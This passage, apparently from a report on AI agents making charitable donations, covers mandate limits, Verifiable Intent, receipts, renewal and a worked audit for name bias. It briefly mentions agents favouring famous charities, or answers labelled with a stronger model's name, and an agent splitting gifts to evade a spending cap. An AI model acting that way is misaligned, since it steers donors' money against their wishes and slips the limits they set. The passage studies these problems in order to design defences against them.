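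Outside enforcement works best for limits that code can compare directly, such as an amount, a date or an account. It is weaker when a language model has to interpret the rule. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort agents' tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting files. In a test with simulated "never" rules, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. A program enforcing a rule such as "only children's health charities" would probably make similar mistakes. Strict limits can also block payments the donor would have been happy with, such as a $52 donation under a $50 cap.

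### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records a user's limits in a form that banks and merchants can check. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), builds the record from signed layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company that issues the credential | The user's identity and the public key of her device | 1 year |
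| Mandate, user present | The user's device | The final purchase and payment | 15 minutes |
| Mandate, agent acting alone | The user's device | Her limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Final records, agent acting alone | The agent | One record for the payment network and one for the merchant | 5 minutes |

Software enforces the limits on amount, payee and merchant, but descriptive details, such as a product's brand or size, are included only for information. A donor's request to support "children's health" would presumably be a descriptive detail, so a payment to the wrong kind of charity could still pass the software's checks.

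In a shopping example from *RAILS* (2026), a user wants a 100-watt charging part from an approved merchant for no more than $60. The agent pays an approved merchant less than $60, and every check on the Verifiable Intent record succeeds, but the part doesn't meet the user's requirement. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) treats Verifiable Intent as an authorization system that needs another system to determine whether the agent did the job. Mastercard leaves dispute resolution out of the Verifiable Intent specification.

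The 30-day limit would also require monthly donors to sign a new mandate each month. A mandate signed on 1 January would expire by 31 January, before the February payment. Signing again each month would give donors regular chances to stop, but would remove much of the convenience of standing authority.

*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, quotes endorsements from payment companies but gives no measurements. No one seems to have published a test of how often Verifiable Intent prevents unwanted payments or whether it settles disputes faster.

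### Receipts, cancellation and renewal

An itemized receipt would list the gift separately from any tip or amount added to cover fees, and give the charity's legal name and registration number. It would also show the date of the next payment and the source of each value, which AP2's receipts don't record. Most donors won't study a receipt every month, so software could compare it with the draft the donor approved and alert her only if something differs.

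With a cancellation window, the platform holds the money for a set period, such as 48 hours, after the donor approves the gift. Benevity's monthly payouts delayed the misdirected Black Lives Matter gifts in a similar way in 2020. The window is useful only if the donor gets a clear notice when it opens and the payment system checks for a cancellation before releasing the money. A delay could do harm after a disaster, so donors should be able to waive it.

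Periodic renewal stops a recurring gift unless the donor extends it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows a limit on the number of payments. With a limit of three, an unintended $50 monthly gift could cost the donor $150 over a year instead of $600.

Renewal would also end some gifts that donors wanted to continue. If a hypothetical 10% of satisfied donors missed each quarterly reminder, 66% would still be giving after a year (0.9⁴). With one renewal a year, 90% would. Charities therefore have good reason to prefer annual renewal. A fair compromise might be to require the first renewal after three months, when a mistaken gift has cost the donor little, and then one each year. No published study appears to have tested any of this with gifts made by agents.

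### An audit that swaps the names

A receipt can show that $50 went to a famous hospital, but not whether the agent would have chosen a less famous one with the same record. To find out, an auditor can give the agent requests that differ only in the charities' names.

An audit can test whether an agent is swayed by a charity's name by having it choose between two children's hospitals that do similar work, one famous and one little known. The auditor writes two short descriptions that would suit either hospital. The famous hospital gets description A in 200 runs and description B in another 200, and the little-known hospital gets the other description each time. Each hospital is listed first in half of the runs, and every run starts in a new session with no memory. An agent that ignores the names should pick each hospital about 200 times.

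In this invented audit, the agent picks the famous name 240 times, a split of 60/40. The standard error, which measures how much the percentage would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The result is 10 percentage points, or four standard errors, from 50%. An unbiased agent would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 audits. The true rate for the famous name is probably between 55% and 65%.

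Smaller biases take far more runs to detect. An auditor would need about 4,900 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 52/48 split. Auditors who test many pairs can also expect false alarms, since about one unbiased pair in 20 will differ from 50/50 by at least two standard errors.

One donor can't detect a 60/40 bias from her own log. If her agent chose between the two hospitals every month, she would have twelve choices after a year, and the standard error would be about 14 points, larger than the 10-point bias. An unbiased agent would pick the famous hospital at least seven times in 39% of such years, and the biased agent would in 67%. Collecting 400 choices at one gift a month would take 33 years. If she set up one recurring gift instead, the log would contain only one choice.

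Nobody ran her requests with the names swapped, so her log also lacks the answers needed for comparison. Betley and colleagues point out that the need for this comparison also makes value leakage hard to remove through training, since a developer can't measure that kind of bias from a single answer.

A bias that no donor could detect can still redirect a lot of money. If 10,000 donors let this agent choose, the famous hospital would get 1,000 more donors than it would from an even split. At $50 a month each, those donors would give it an extra $600,000 a year.

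The audit wouldn't prove that the preference is unreasonable, because a famous name may be a sign of a good reputation, and some donors would want the agent to consider it. An auditor also can't use this method to compare the malaria charity with the hospital, because a description that suited both would have to leave out the work they do. When charities do different work, auditors need to know what the donors wanted.

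Records of real gifts could help if they included the source of each value. A platform could then count only the gifts where the agent, not the donor, chose the charity. Fundraise Up doesn't store the donor's conversation with the agent, so the agent would have to pass on the source. The platform could publish totals without revealing anyone's gifts.

Telling an agent to be fair may not remove a bias that an audit has found. Betley and colleagues gave that instruction to the two coding agents that favored answers labeled with a more capable model's name, and it removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A developer who tried this fix would have to run the audit again.

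### Too many questions

One objection is that a donor delegates a gift to avoid these decisions. If the agent asks her about the cause, presents three charities, shows the source of eleven fields and later asks for renewal, she might as well fill in the form herself.

The reply is that the amount of checking can depend on how much money is involved, whether the charity is new to her and whether the payment will repeat. The limits here are only an illustration:

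| Gift | Before payment | After payment |
|---|---|---|
| $20 to a charity she has approved before | No question, if it is within her monthly limit | Receipt |
| $50 once to a new charity | A question about the cause, then a summary to approve | Receipt and 48-hour window |
| $50 a month to a new charity | The same, with three charities to choose from | Receipt, 48-hour window and renewal |

The amount should be the total the user is committing to, so $50 a month for a year counts as $600. Ordinary code should apply these rules and add up the payments, because otherwise an agent could avoid a $100 limit by splitting $500 into ten gifts.

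This answers most of the objection, because a regular donor would see few questions after the start. It is less convincing for her first gift, when everything is new and she is deciding whether the agent is worth using. Rules may also save less time than the drop in prompts suggests. In Yan's study, people who set their own rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their total time, including writing the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, which could be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use.

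An agent could ask even fewer questions by predicting the donor's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicts which data people would let an agent use. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time. For people with no earlier decisions to learn from, its accuracy was 66.9%. An error rate of one in three is far too high for choosing a charity, but a good prediction could still replace a question about something minor, such as which of two linked cards to use.

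Some donors want the agent to decide, and they can answer the first question with "you choose". The record would then distinguish a donor who deliberately left the choice of charity to the agent from one who didn't realize she had left it open.

### The $50 gift, redesigned

Under these designs, the donor who asks for "$50 a month to something that helps children's health" gets one question first: "Should this pay for hospital care in the US, disease prevention abroad, or something else?" The wording and order of the options could influence her, so the developer would need to shuffle them and include them in audits. She picks hospital care. The assistant shows her three hospital charities and the rule that selected them, and she chooses one, here given an invented name. Only then does she see a prompt to approve:

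```
APPROVE A MONTHLY GIFT?
$50 a month for 3 months. Most you can be charged: $150.

WHERE THIS CAME FROM
Cause           Children's hospital care    You answered
Charity         Lakeside Children's         You chose from 3
                Hospital Foundation
                EIN 00-0000000
Use of gift     Where most needed           Page preset
Total charge    $50 each month              You said
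Currency        US dollars                  Assumed: US address
Frequency       Monthly                     You said
Fee cover       No                          Your $50 limit

(page had ticked yes)
Platform tip    $0                          Your $50 limit

(page had set $8.25)
Tax statement   None made                   Not needed for this gift
Marketing       No                          Standing rule
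Paid from       Card ending 1234            Assumed: only linked card

First payment   3 January 2027. Cancel free of charge before then.
Last payment    3 March 2027, unless you renew.

[Approve]   [Change something]   [Don't give]
```

The prompt is longer than "Donate $50 to this charity?", but the user has already made the most important choice. Three lines come from an assumption or a page preset, and a designer could highlight them so she checks them first. The software treated "$50" as the total charge, so it declined both the fee and the tip without prompting her. She can change that if she wants the hospital to receive the full $50.

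If a user approves on 1 January, her signature covers one charity and three payments of exactly $50. The wallet enforces those limits and checks for a cancellation before each payment. In late March, the assistant asks whether she wants to continue. If she doesn't answer, the gift ends at $150, even if she would have liked to keep giving.
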